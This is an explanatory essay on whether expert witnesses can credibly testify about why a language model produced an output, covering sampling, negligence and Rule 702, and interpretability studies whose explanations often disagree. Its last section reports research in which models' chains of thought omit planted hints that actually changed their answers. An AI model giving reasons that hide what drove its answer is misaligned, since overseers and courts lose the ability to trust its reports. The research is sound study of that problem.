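# Explaining large language models to lay audiences, and whether experts can testify credibly about opaque AI decisions

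## What an expert witness is asked, and what kind of thing a language model is

A large language model is a program with billions of learned numbers that produces text one small piece at a time, by computing how probable each possible next piece is. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on models of this kind. An expert witness is a person with specialised knowledge whom a court allows to give an opinion on a disputed matter, or to teach the judge and jury something they need to decide it. When somebody suffers harm after a model has given advice, written code or taken an action, and a court must decide whether anyone should pay for it, lawyers, jurors and the public want to know why the system did what it did. Nobody, including the engineers who built the system, can yet answer that question completely. They can answer parts of it, some parts well, so how much an expert can help depends largely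 on which part the court needs.

### How a language model produces text

A model works on numbers, so a separate program, the tokenizer, first cuts the text into tokens (whole words, fragments of words, punctuation marks) and gives each one a number. It also converts the model's output from numbers back into text. One common method for choosing the tokens, byte pair encoding, starts from single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges the pair of neighbours that occurs most often in a large sample of text. "The" becomes one token, while the name of an uncommon medicine may take four or five. Suzuki and Wang, in *Probabilistic Language Models and Sampling*, describe the method as a compromise, because longer tokens make sequences shorter, but a vocabulary of only whole words could not represent a word missing from it.

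The model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies and adds using the model's weights, which are numbers set during training. An operation called attention brings information from earlier tokens' lists into the current token's list, so "dose" gets a different list after "missed" than after "lethal". The last layer gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

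Bryn Mawr College's slides *LLMs* (2025) describe text generation as two repeated steps. The model computes P(wᵢ | w₍<ᵢ₎), the probability of the next token wᵢ given all the tokens before it, and then draws one token from that distribution. It adds the token to the text and repeats both steps until it draws a token that marks the end. The model answers questions the same way. To find out whether a sentence is favourable, a user can enter "The sentiment of the sentence 'I like Jackie Chan' is:" and see whether "positive" or "negative" gets the higher probability.

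Since each token depends on the ones before it, the probability of a whole answer is a product:

P(answer | prompt) = P(w₁ | prompt) × P(w₂ | prompt, w₁) × … × P(wₙ | prompt, w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

An unlucky early draw therefore affects the rest of the reply. If the first word happens to be "Yes", the model has to continue from "Yes".

Designers choose how the draw works. A slide in the University of Washington's *Large Language Models* shows the opening "The city of Paris is" completed under three settings. Greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token, gives "the capital of France". Pure sampling, which draws from the entire distribution, gives "accordion Tuesday gravel". That is a caricature, but improbable tokens are very numerous and one of them will come up now and then. Nucleus sampling draws only from the most probable tokens, up to a set share of the total probability (90 percent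 on the slide), and gives "known for its stunning architecture". Another setting, the temperature T, divides the scores s(w) before they become probabilities:

P_T(w) = exp(s(w)/T) / Σ exp(s(w′)/T)

Suppose there are only two candidate tokens, with scores of 2 and 1. At a temperature of 1, the first has a probability of about 73 percent. At 0.5 its probability is 88 percent, and at 2 it is 62 percent. Someone changed only the temperature setting, while the weights and the question stayed the same.

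A single output is thus one of many that the system could have produced, and the same question may get a different answer if asked again. This is awkward for a court, whose record usually contains one conversation. Researchers deal with this by resampling, which means rerunning the model many times from the same point, sometimes with one thing changed, to see how often its behaviour changes.

### Why no line of code contains the reason

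A person could trace the probabilities in older language models. An n-gram model counts how often each word follows the previous word or few words in a body of text, so anyone who doubts a probability can look up the counts. Vassar College's *Large Language Models Part 1* (2025) contrasts this with large language models, which learn by guessing the next word. During training, the program computes a probability distribution for the next token in a real text and compares it with the token that actually came next. The usual measure of error, −log P(actual token), is zero when the model gave the right token a probability of one and grows as that probability falls. An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and the process repeats over an enormous quantity of text. Developers usually then train the model further on example conversations and ratings of answers, so that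 it replies to questions instead of just continuing text.

In conventional software, a programmer might have written a line that shows message B if a patient has missed a dose and the next one is less than twelve hours away. If message B is wrong, somebody can find that line, and usually also who wrote it and when. A language model's code has no such line. It consists mostly of instructions to multiply arrays of numbers, and the same instructions run whether the user wants a poem or a dosage. Answers differ because of the input, the weights and the random draw, and no person chose the weights one by one. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, describes AI behaviour as "neither explicitly programmed nor entirely foreseeable" by developers or deployers. He argues that this weakens the direct link between human intent and what the system does, which makes existing tort law (the law of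 civil wrongs) harder to apply.

People often call a language model a black box, a phrase that conflates secrecy with difficulty of interpretation. Companies keep the weights of many models secret, though a court can in principle order them to disclose the weights. But a witness with full access could print every weight, and every intermediate number behind a given answer, and still not have an explanation in words of why the model produced that answer.

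*Reference Guide on Artificial Intelligence* (Baker and Hobart, 2025) introduces US federal judges to the subject. It appears in the fourth edition of the Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence, which the Federal Judicial Center distributes to the federal judiciary. Baker and Hobart explain that language models represent parts of words as numbers and use statistics to complete sentences, and they warn that machine "learning" is mathematical and unlike human learning. They are less precise about attention, writing that the model predicts which numerical representations "from the training data" will best complete a phrase. A reader could take this to mean that the model searches stored documents. Some products add a search tool, but the model itself has only its weights, which carry the combined effect of all the text it trained on. An expert may have to correct that impression before teaching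 a jury how the model works.

### An invented case, and four meanings of "why"

In an invented case, a pharmacy offers a chatbot on its website. The pharmacy licenses the underlying large language model from another company, and pharmacy staff wrote the chatbot's standing instructions. A customer who has missed a dose of a prescribed medicine asks what to do. The chatbot's reply is to double the next dose. The customer does so, is injured and sues the pharmacy. The pharmacy's records contain the whole conversation.

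The customer's lawyer asks an expert: why did it do that? The expert has to find out what the lawyer means.

The question may be about the input. The model received the customer's message, the standing instructions and any earlier turns of the conversation, and some of those words did more than others to make the answer likely. An expert can investigate this by changing one part of the input and running the system again, which requires access to the system but not a theory of how it works internally.

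Or the lawyer may want to know which components of the model turned those words into that answer. Interpretability research tries to explain a model's outputs from the computations inside it. Researchers often look for a circuit, a subset of the model's components and connections said to produce one behaviour. They call an explanation faithful if it matches what produced the output, whether or not it sounds convincing. Asking the chatbot does not settle the question, because its reply is more text from the same sampling process. The same caution applies to a chain of thought, the reasoning text that many models write before or while they answer.

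Someone else may ask what in the training made the model tend to answer this way. Baker and Hobart give a simple example from another kind of system. If a university trained an admissions algorithm on its records from the 1960s, before many American colleges accepted women, the algorithm might well not recommend admitting women. That tendency is easy to trace to the data. In a language model, though, every passage about missed doses, right or wrong, may have changed the weights a little, and a great many passages about other things may have too.

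People also decide whether to put a chatbot in front of patients and how much to test it. Baker and Hobart follow the IBM researcher Kush Varshney in dividing the life of a machine-learning system into six stages: specifying the problem, understanding the data, preparing the data, modelling, evaluation, and deployment with monitoring. People make choices at each stage. They pick the measure of success, and Baker and Hobart imagine a foreign-aid algorithm whose success could be measured by a country's economic growth or by the share of its children who get schooling and vaccines. They decide which data to discard and whether to keep checking the system after release, when accuracy can fall because real inputs differ from the training data. A system trained to recognise tanks at night might mistake an air-conditioning unit on the side of a building for a tank. Documents and ordinary witnesses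 can often show what people chose, without anyone examining the model's internals.

An expert can answer one of these questions fully without being able to answer the others. One expert might show that the advice to double the dose disappears when a certain sentence is removed from the standing instructions, but not know which components responded to that sentence. Another who could map the circuit accurately might still be unable to tell the court whether anyone tested the chatbot before patients used it.

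### What a claimant has to prove

Which of the four matters depends on the legal claim. In negligence, the claim for harm that carelessness causes, the person suing must show that each part of the case is more than 50 percent likely to be true. US lawyers call this standard the preponderance of the evidence. The wording of the claim varies from state to state, as the legal publication Lawfare points out, but the parts are much the same everywhere. The teaching site Open Casebook counts five:

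- duty: the defendant owed the claimant some care;
- breach: the defendant failed to take the care that a reasonable person or company would have taken;
- factual cause: the breach in fact brought about the harm;
- legal cause, or proximate cause: the harm is close enough to the breach for the law to hold the defendant responsible;
- damage: the claimant suffered harm of a kind that the law recognises.

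Courts usually use a "but for" test for factual cause. Lewis & Clark Law School's *The Prima-Facie Case for Negligence* describes the test as whether the claimant would have escaped the harm if the defendant had acted as a reasonable person would have. In limited circumstances, or in some places, the breach need only have been a "substantial factor". For legal cause, a reasonable person must have been able to foresee harm of the same general type. On that wording, a defendant need not have foreseen the particular sentence a program produced, which matters for software whose sentences nobody can predict.

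Many courts list four elements and treat cause as one of them. The University of British Columbia's UBC Wiki reports that some scholars object to this because it combines two separate ideas, factual cause and legal cause. Their objection has merit where AI is concerned. Experiments on the system may help establish factual cause, which concerns what would have happened otherwise, but they can't settle legal cause, which is largely a judgement about how far responsibility should reach.

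Nothing on the list refers to a machine's internal workings. Breach concerns what people did, and Lawfare describes a negligence regime for AI as one that examines whether creators took enough care in design, testing, deployment and maintenance. Factual cause does involve the system, because the claimant must say what the chatbot would have produced if those people had behaved differently.

### What a court requires of an expert

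Most witnesses testify to facts they know first-hand, but an expert may also give an opinion. The National Academies' *The Admissibility of Expert Testimony* (2025), another chapter of the judges' manual, describes the trial judge in US federal courts as a gatekeeper for expert testimony. If the other side objects, the judge must decide whether the testimony is reliable enough for the jury to consider.

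The governing text is Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, last amended with effect from December 1, 2023. A witness may qualify through "knowledge, skill, experience, training, or education", so a doctorate is not essential. The party that calls the expert must then satisfy the court that four things are "more likely than not" true. In the U.S. Code's *Rule 702* (2023) they are:

- (a) the expert's specialised knowledge "will help the trier of fact" (the jury, or a judge sitting without one) to understand the evidence or decide a disputed fact;
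- (b) the testimony rests on "sufficient facts or data";
- (c) it comes from "reliable principles and methods";
- (d) the opinion "reflects a reliable application" of those principles and methods to the case at hand.

Court decisions illustrate the last three requirements. In *Stephens v. Union Pacific Railroad*, two experts blamed a man's cancer on asbestos that his father had carried home on his work clothes. Neither knew how much asbestos the father had been exposed to at work, so they lacked the data that (b) requires. In *Ruiz-Troche v. Pepsi Cola*, a trial judge excluded a pharmacologist's estimate of a driver's cocaine dose because other pharmacologists used a different technique. The appeals court reversed the decision because, under what is now (c), a judge may not choose between two methods when both are reliable. *General Electric v. Joiner* illustrates the failure that (d) is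 meant to prevent. Experts attributed a man's lung cancer to industrial chemicals, relying partly on a study in which infant mice had developed a different cancer. The Supreme Court found the "analytical gap" between the data and the conclusion too wide.

Many judges had been leaving weaknesses in (b) and (d) for the jury to weigh, so the 2023 amendment made clear that the party offering the expert must meet the burden of proof before the judge. It also tightened (d) against overstatement. The National Academies chapter gives the example of a telephone expert who told a jury precisely where a defendant's phone had been. The expert's method may have been sound, but it could place the phone only within a general area. Anyone who testifies about the inside of a language model faces the same temptation to claim more than the method can support.

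Much of Rule 702 comes from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), in which parents claimed that an anti-nausea drug had caused birth defects. Before *Daubert*, most courts used the Frye test, from a 1923 decision on polygraph evidence, which admitted a scientific technique only if scientists in the field generally accepted it. *Daubert* made general acceptance one of five considerations. The other four are whether anyone has tested or could test the technique, whether it has been peer reviewed and published, its known or potential error rate, and whether standards control its use. None of the five is decisive, and a judge may add others, such as whether the expert has dealt with obvious alternative explanations. In *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999), the Supreme Court extended the judge's gatekeeping duty to testimony from engineers and every other kind of expert, who must use "the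 same level of intellectual rigor" in court as in their ordinary work.

The standard for admitting expert testimony is lower than Chief Justice Rehnquist made it sound when he complained in *Daubert* that the decision would turn judges into "amateur scientists". According to the committee notes printed with the rule in the U.S. Code, a party has to show that an expert's opinion is reliable, not that it is correct, and exclusion was still the exception in 2000. The notes also preserve an older, more modest role for experts, who may teach the jury general principles, such as how blood clots, without applying them to the case or even knowing its facts. The witness must be qualified, and the testimony must be reliable, useful and relevant to the dispute. In this role, an expert could explain tokens, weights and sampling without offering an opinion on why a model gave a particular answer.

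In England and Wales, an expert's duty to help the court overrides any obligation to the party who instructs or pays them, under rule 35.3 of the Ministry of Justice's *Part 35*.

### Mechanism, behaviour and process testimony

Expert evidence about a language model can have three subjects. Mechanism testimony is about what inside the model produced the output. In the pharmacy case, a witness might say that certain components responded to the mention of a missed dose and raised the probability of the word "double". Behaviour testimony is about how often a system does something under stated conditions, such as how many times in a thousand runs the same message brings the same advice. Process testimony is about how people designed, tested, deployed and monitored the system, such as which questions the pharmacy's staff tried before launch and what they did about the bad answers.

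These are working labels with no legal standing, and Rule 702 applies to all three kinds of testimony. A witness may move between them within a few sentences, and a juror could easily mistake a statement about frequency for one about mechanism. The labels also do not match the four meanings of "why" one for one. Evidence about training, for example, can fall under any of the three. A developer's records of what went into the training data can support process testimony. A comparison of the model's answers before and after a round of training is behaviour testimony. A claim about what that training changed inside the model, and how the change led to the advice, is mechanism testimony.

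## Tests of whether explanations of a model's inner workings agree

An expert testifying about how a model produced an output would rely on experiments that interfere with the model's components while it runs. A court would want to know whether a second expert studying the same model and output would reach the same explanation. Studies published in 2026 suggest that the second expert often would not.

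### Switching components off and swapping their activity

A layer of a language model has two main kinds of component. Attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens. MLP (multi-layer perceptron) blocks then transform each token's list of numbers separately, using thousands of simple units called neurons that each output one number. The numbers a component outputs on a particular run are its activations. Anyone who has the model's weights can record the activations and overwrite some of them partway through a run, then let the run continue.

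Ablation switches a component off by replacing its activations with zeros, or with their average over many other texts, so the researcher can see how the answer changes. Activation patching copies activations from one run of the model into another. Interpretability researchers often use an unfinished sentence in which Mary and John go to a shop and John then hands an apple to somebody. A competent model fills in "Mary". The researcher also runs a version in which Mary hands over the apple, copies one attention head's activations from that run into the first, and checks whether "John" has become more probable. If it has, the head was probably carrying information about who gave the apple to whom. In the pharmacy case, one run might use the customer's message about a missed dose and the other a message about a dose taken on time.

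The result of replacing neurons' activations can depend on what replaces them. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) gave a small model ten two-option questions about capital cities and selected 12 neurons that seemed to matter. Setting these neurons to zero cut the gap between the right and wrong options' scores by 27 percent, while setting 12 random neurons to zero had almost no effect. But the gap hardly changed when Yavuz replaced the selected neurons' activations with those from other capital questions. The activations were nearly the same whichever city the question was about, so there was no sign that these neurons carried information about Paris in particular. An expert who had tried only zeros could have told a jury in good faith that they held the answer "Paris".

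### How researchers find a circuit

To find a circuit, researchers treat the model as a network of components, with connections that carry one component's output to another's input. They collect hundreds of prompts of one type, each with a right and a wrong answer. They then score each connection by how much the model's answer changes when they replace the activity passing along it. Testing connections one at a time is slow, so most researchers use a shortcut from calculus that estimates all the scores at once. They keep the highest-scoring connections, disable the rest and check whether the model still gives the right answers.

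Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, use a common formula for the result:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

Here m is the right answer's lead over the wrong one. G is the whole model, C is the model with only the circuit left working, and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. If the lead is 4 for the whole model, 0 with everything ablated and 3.2 for the circuit, the circuit scores 0.8, which researchers generally accept as a pass. "Faithfulness" has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary use. A high score means the circuit is enough to produce the behaviour, but it doesn't rule out that another circuit would also be enough.

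### Attribution graphs

Circuits made of heads, blocks or neurons are hard to describe because each of these parts tends to have several unrelated functions. To try to avoid this problem, researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, trained a second set of units, called features, to imitate the MLP blocks (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, *Circuit Tracing*, March 2025). The training favours solutions in which few features are active at once, and people can often name what a feature responds to, such as Texas or a rhyme.

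For a given prompt, the researchers substitute the features for the MLP blocks and add corrections for the substitute's errors, so that the final output matches the original exactly. They also hold the attention patterns fixed at their values from the original run. The effects of earlier features on a later one then add up, and a program can calculate how much each feature contributed to each later feature and to the answer. The resulting attribution graph may have millions of connections even for a short prompt. Pruning cuts the number of nodes to about a tenth but loses about 20 percent of the behaviour explained. A person then reads the texts that activate each remaining feature, labels it, groups similar features and draws a simplified diagram. Because the diagram describes the substitute, the researchers then suppress or boost the features in the original model and check whether the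 output changes as expected from the diagram.

The best-known example comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answered "Austin". The graph showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce Austin. The researchers then suppressed the Texas features and activated California features found with a similar prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento", which is good evidence that it had used the state as an intermediate step. The same graph also had direct connections from Dallas to Austin that skipped Texas. Lindsey and colleagues write that such parallel mechanisms are "the rule, not the exception".

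They estimate that their graphs gave "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This figure is rough and rests on their own judgment of a tool they built, and their published examples come from the successes. Even in those examples, they say, the graphs capture a small fraction of what the model did. They also warn that someone using the method to audit a model for dangerous reasoning would have a "very significant likelihood" of missing the computation that mattered.

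The substitute often diverges from the original without the corrections, which nobody can interpret. When Ameisen and colleagues tested this on an 18-layer model, using prompts that left out the easiest predictions, the best substitute chose the same next token as the original only half the time. The graphs also show what information the attention heads moved from one token to another but not why they moved it. In the pharmacy case, the lawyer may want to know why the model picked up one sentence of the standing instructions and not the next, but the graph doesn't show this.

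Outsiders can now make attribution graphs for models with public weights, using the free software announced in Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025). In 2026 several groups automated the slow manual steps. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, had a language model sort the features into groups. On 100 prompts like the Dallas one, it produced a group for the intermediate step 97 times. *ADAG* (2026) applies a similar system to an open model with 8 billion weights, and its test material includes harmful medical advice. The 97 percent comes from one type of short prompt, for which the researchers already knew what the intermediate step should be, so it does not replace the earlier figure of a quarter.

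Researchers have no known correct answer against which to check an explanation of an ordinary model. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) therefore used 84 very small models that other researchers had built from known programs. AI agents were given the circuit in each model and had to work out by experiment what its components did. The best agent labelled 79 percent of the components correctly, and another correctly described what 83 percent of the circuits were for. On a circuit for adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B, a model trained in the ordinary way, the best agent explained 8 of 10 components correctly. These are good results for a task that used to need a specialist's time, although the agents started from circuits that somebody had already chosen.

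### Two circuits that pass the same test

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to human emotions, because the researchers had deliberately left out a statistical correction. The paper collects cases in which interpretability methods gave plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which had learned nothing. One of its own tests used simple classifiers to tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones based on the activations of BERT, an older language model. The classifiers beat guessing at every layer, but they did not do significantly better than the same classifiers on copies of BERT with random weights.

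Comparison with a random network catches that kind of error. An appendix to the paper describes a problem that would remain even with perfect statistics. Its example is a tiny model whose input X is either 0 or 1. Two components, A and B, each copy the input. The output Y is 1 if either A or B is 1, so Y always equals X.

The usual way to find the circuit is to keep some components and set the rest to 0. The output still equals X if we keep only A, only B, or both, so three circuits have a perfect score. Only the empty circuit fails, because its output is always 0, which is wrong whenever X is 1. Preferring the smallest circuit narrows the choice to A alone or B alone, but no neutral rule can choose between them because they are interchangeable. Ablation in the full model would be even more misleading. Switching off either component changes nothing, because the other still produces the right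 output, so a careless analyst could conclude that neither matters.

Researchers can fix this by also testing whether each circuit matches the model when they change values inside it. Suppose X is 0 and a researcher forces A to 1. The real model outputs 1, but a circuit containing only B predicts 0 because it leaves out A. Forcing B to 1 instead reveals the same error in the circuit containing only A.

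| Circuit kept | Ordinary test | A forced to 1 while X = 0 (model outputs 1) | B forced to 1 while X = 0 (model outputs 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | fails when X = 1 | predicts 0, wrong | predicts 0, wrong |
| A only | passes | predicts 1, right | predicts 0, wrong |
| B only | passes | predicts 0, wrong | predicts 1, right |
| A and B | passes | predicts 1, right | predicts 1, right |

If X is 1 with probability p, each one-component circuit is wrong with probability 1 − p on the test that exposes its error. Only the circuit with both components passes every test, so the added interventions restore a single answer.

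In the pharmacy case, suppose component A responds to a badly written sentence in the standing instructions, component B responds to the way the customer phrased the question, and either is enough to produce the advice to double the dose. The customer's expert finds the circuit containing A and blames the pharmacy's instructions, while the pharmacy's expert finds the one containing B and blames the customer's wording. Both have run a recognised test correctly, and both circuits pass. On that evidence, an honest expert would report that either circuit is enough to produce the advice.

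Researchers know in advance where the toy model's two pathways are, but a backup pathway in a large network may operate only in certain contexts. Finding interventions that would separate such pathways is an open problem, according to *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*.

Interventions can also mislead. A swap test forces A to the value it would have on a different input, like exchanging Texas for California. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that something the model does not use can pass such a test. A computer search for a feature can link a pattern of activity that distinguishes inputs with an unrelated pattern that pushes the output in one direction. In one model, the researchers found a "feature" through which the gender of a sentence's subject controlled whether the verb was singular or plural, although gender does not affect this in English. In Llama-3.1-8B,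 they found one that seemed to represent carrying the one in two-digit addition. Swapping it changed the tens digit as expected, but removing it only lowered the model's accuracy from 99.1 to 98.8 percent. Other components may have compensated, but more likely the model barely used it. The search was slightly more flexible than the kind researchers normally use, which did not consistently find the false features. The study therefore doesn't discredit the Texas experiment, but an opposing lawyer could fairly ask how flexible the expert's search was.

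### One task analysed 15,840 ways

The two-pathway model is hypothetical, and real analysts might agree well enough in practice. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) tested whether they do, prompted by the technical documentation that EU law requires for high-risk AI systems. The study used GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 124 million weights, and the task of completing sentences like the one about Mary and John.

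An analyst looking for a circuit has to make several choices, and Mahale varied seven of them:

- the method for scoring connections;
- the way of switching components off;
- the altered text that supplies replacement activations;
- the measure of success;
- the threshold that determines how large the circuit is;
- the wording of the prompts;
- the random sample of prompts.

Every option came from a published implementation, and Mahale registered the plan before the main run. One of the seven scoring methods crashed on this task, which left 15,840 combinations. No circuit met the threshold in 8,279 of these. The other 7,561 each produced a circuit, which a fixed program turned into a short statement of whether the behaviour was mainly in early, middle or late layers and how many components it was spread over.

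There were nine different statements. Mahale's main measure is the probability F that two analyses picked at random give different ones:

F = 1 − Σ n(n − 1) / (N(N − 1))

N is 7,561, and n is the number of analyses that gave a particular statement, with the sum running over all nine statements. F is 73.2 percent, and with nine possible statements it could not have been much above 89 percent. The most common statement accounted for 41.1 percent of analyses and the next for 28.5 percent. These two contradict each other, as one places the behaviour in the early layers and the other in the late layers. Across all nine statements, 47.9 percent of analyses placed the behaviour in the early layers, 43.6 percent in the late layers and the rest in the middle.

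The circuits had little in common. The median overlap between pairs of circuits was 4 percent, measured as the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. Whether one circuit got a prompt right was also almost unrelated to whether another did (a kappa of 0.015, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). This is evidence against the circuits being different wirings of the same mechanism, because such circuits should succeed and fail on the same prompts.

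The 73.2 percent figure should be read with caution because it comes from comparing circuits of very different sizes. A third of the analyses that yielded a claim ended with just 10 connections, and more than a quarter ended with 10,000, out of 32,491 in the model. Accuracy ranged from 51 to 95 percent and apparently rose with size, so the smallest circuits got barely half the prompts right, and no careful expert would testify to one of them. When Mahale dropped size from the statement and compared only circuits with equal numbers of connections, disagreement fell to 27.1 percent.

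But this average overstates agreement because it includes 2,692 analyses with 5,000 or more connections, which never disagreed. Random selections of that size never disagreed either, since they touch every component in the model. Among circuits of equal size with 10 to 2,000 connections, the fuller statements differed in 34 to 58 percent of pairs, depending on the size.

Fixing in advance the most influential choice, the measure of success, still left 59.4 percent of pairs in disagreement. A simplified version of the statement, written for a person affected by a decision and limited to two possible values, differed in 39.5 percent of pairs.

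Mahale's results suggest that circuits carry some information. At equal sizes, the statements from real circuits differed in 27.5 percent of pairs, against 42.3 percent for random selections of connections. The study's main limitation is that it covers one small, old model and one task. Mahale had planned to repeat it on a second small model, Pythia-160m, but had not done so when the paper appeared in August 2026. The threshold also removed analyses unevenly, so one of the four measures of success accounts for 52 percent of the surviving analyses instead of a quarter. The exact percentages could change a good deal in another setting.

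### Circuits and neuron groups in newer models

Studies of newer and larger models use different designs from Mahale's but find related problems. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied five models with roughly 2 to 4 billion weights on six tasks, including addition and school science questions. They found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 examples per task, then tested whether the same parts recurred across examples and whether those parts were specific to the task.

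At the level of heads and blocks, circuits were similar across examples but barely specific to their task. Under one of the two scoring methods, 88.6 percent of a typical example's circuit consisted of components that appeared in at least half the examples. But ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit did. Such a circuit may consist mostly of components that the model needs for every task. Neurons showed the opposite pattern. Ablating a task's own neurons lowered accuracy on that task by 29.4 points more than ablating another task's, but only about 4 percent of a typical example's circuit consisted of neurons that recurred in at least half the examples. This is a problem for a witness who has to explain a single conversation, because a neuron circuit found by studying dosage questions in general might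 have little in common with the one at work when this customer asked.

Li and Subramani also compared their two scoring methods on the same task, and the resulting head-and-block circuits had an overlap of 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1. One method's circuits for two different tasks overlapped more, at 0.56. An expert's choice of method could therefore affect the circuit more than the behaviour under study does.

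Some disagreement between explanations may arise because a model handles similar questions in different ways. Rai and colleagues mixed arithmetic problems with questions about which object was in which box, and looked for one circuit in Llama-3.1-8B that handled both. The circuit scored 0.92 on the arithmetic and 0.70 on the boxes, at least as good as circuits found for each task separately. But the arithmetic circuit scored −0.17 on boxes, and the box circuit scored 0.12 on arithmetic. The mixed circuit had combined two mechanisms, which could not be seen from its good scores. They then compared variants of a single task, such as the same sentence in the active and the passive. Each circuit worked on the other's variant in only 43 of 136 pairs. In 86 pairs one circuit worked on the other's variant but not the reverse, and in 7 neither did.

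Yavuz's second experiment bears most directly on whether an explanation is the only one, and its result is the most encouraging. It used three models with between 1 and 1.7 billion weights and questions that take two steps, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" The intermediate answer is Simba, and the final answer is Scar. For each question, Yavuz selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a run on the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). In most cases, the model's preferred answer changed from the final one to the intermediate one, as from Scar to Simba. Doing the same with 12 random neurons never had this effect.

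Twelve neurons have 4,096 possible subsets, few enough to test them all. Changing the answer rarely required all twelve. For the Lion King question, the smallest subset that changed the answer had four neurons in one model, seven in another and eight in the third. Yavuz then looked for pairs of subsets that had no neuron in common and were each sufficient to change the answer. Across the three models, the full set of twelve had changed the answer in 28 cases. Such a pair existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the model's original lead for the right answer was small, but in only 4 of the 13 where it was large.

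This makes sense, since many more different small pushes can tip a narrow preference than a strong one. If it holds more widely, a mechanism witness could explain an answer that the model strongly favoured more confidently than a near tie. The finding is still tentative, because Yavuz chose the dividing line between small and large after seeing some of the results. The search for alternatives also covered only the 12 selected neurons, so a confident answer might still have alternatives elsewhere in the model. The experiment did not look at improbable outputs. If the pharmacy's chatbot gives the dangerous advice three times in a thousand, the customer's lawyer wants an explanation of a rare output, which the finding about confident answers does little to provide.

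### Whether an explanation has to be unique

Many researchers would reply that an explanation can be useful without being the only one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes this view. It treats an explanation as a simplified model built to answer a chosen set of questions, and judges it by whether it predicts what the network will do and helps people control it. Different purposes therefore call for different explanations, but how well an explanation performs is objective once researchers have fixed the questions, the kinds of explanation allowed and the measure of error. Others hold that a network carries out one particular algorithm, which researchers should try to discover. The paper argues that they need uniqueness even more, since they can't claim to have found the true algorithm while the evidence fits several.

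The practical view is sound for engineering, because somebody who wants the model to stop giving a bad answer needs only one intervention that works, even if five others would also work. It is also enough for some purposes in court. An expert can use the Dallas example to teach a jury that a model can go through intermediate steps without claiming anything about the pharmacy's chatbot. An expert could also testify that changing certain components changes the chatbot's advice, which Yavuz would call proof that a sufficient intervention exists.

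It fails when the parties disagree about which of two things produced the output, which is also when they are most likely to hire an expert on the model's inner workings. An explanation that traces the advice to the pharmacy's instructions is of little use to the customer unless it rules out the customer's wording as the source. Litigation makes the problem worse because an expert witness, unlike a researcher, has a client who needs a particular answer, such as that the early layers were responsible. A party could run thousands of defensible analyses, find that 41 percent point one way and 28 percent the other, and call an expert to present one that supports its case, and the expert might not know about the rest.

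Mahale proposes a safeguard against this. The analyst lists every setting that a competent person could defend, publishes the program that turns circuits into statements, runs all the combinations and reports what share of them support the statement. Mahale's strictest standard requires 95 percent agreement and the loosest 80 percent. Agreement for GPT-2 small was 41 percent. A judge applying *Daubert* would find such a number helpful, because the judge must consider error rates and controlling standards, and circuit discovery has no settled version of either. But the number would measure only how often the analyses agree. The 41 percent is not the probability that the early layers were responsible, and 95 percent of analyses could agree on a wrong answer if every available method ignored the same part of the computation.

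A court can sometimes answer its question without deciding which explanation of the model is right. In the pharmacy example, one expert proposes circuit A and the other circuit B. If the question is whether better instructions would have prevented the harm, each expert can delete the bad sentence from the instructions and run the chatbot again. The chatbot still advises doubling the dose because the customer's wording is enough on its own to produce that advice, and both experts have to accept this result whichever circuit they believe in.

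## Tests of whether a model's own account of its reasons is true

Few jurors could follow a dispute about a model's circuits, but they can follow a reason in plain English, and a language model will supply one. In the pharmacy case, that reason could take three forms. The model may have written a chain of thought before it replied, perhaps with the line "one dose missed, so two are due". The customer may have gone back after the injury, asked the model why it gave that answer, and received an explanation and an apology. Or an expert might ask the model to report on its own internal state. Lay people tend to trust fluent explanations, and models write fluently whether or not the content is true. Researchers test the three forms separately because a model could be reliable in one and not in another.

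### Planting a hint

To check a model's stated reason, a researcher has to know the real one, and the easiest way is to put it in the prompt. Turpin and colleagues did this in 2023. In some of their prompts, the right answer to every sample multiple-choice question was the first option. In others, a supposed expert suggested an answer. Both shifted the models' answers, but the chains of thought did not mention either influence, as Young recounts in *Lie to Me* (2026).

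In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions and measured how often models mentioned the hint in their chain of thought when it had changed their answer. By Young's account, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in 25 percent of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 percent. Chains of thought that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a long explanation may still be incomplete.

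Young then ran a similar test on 12 models with public weights. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint, then again with a hint that pointed to a randomly chosen wrong answer. Young counted the hint as the influence if the answer changed to the hinted one, which happened in 10,276 cases. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, read the chains of thought and judged that 69.7 percent of them relied on the hint, from 39.7 percent for the worst model to 89.9 percent for the best. Larger models did not do noticeably better.

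A second count accepted any chain of thought containing telltale phrases such as "professor believes", and passed only the remainder to a panel of three other models. The two counts sometimes differ widely:

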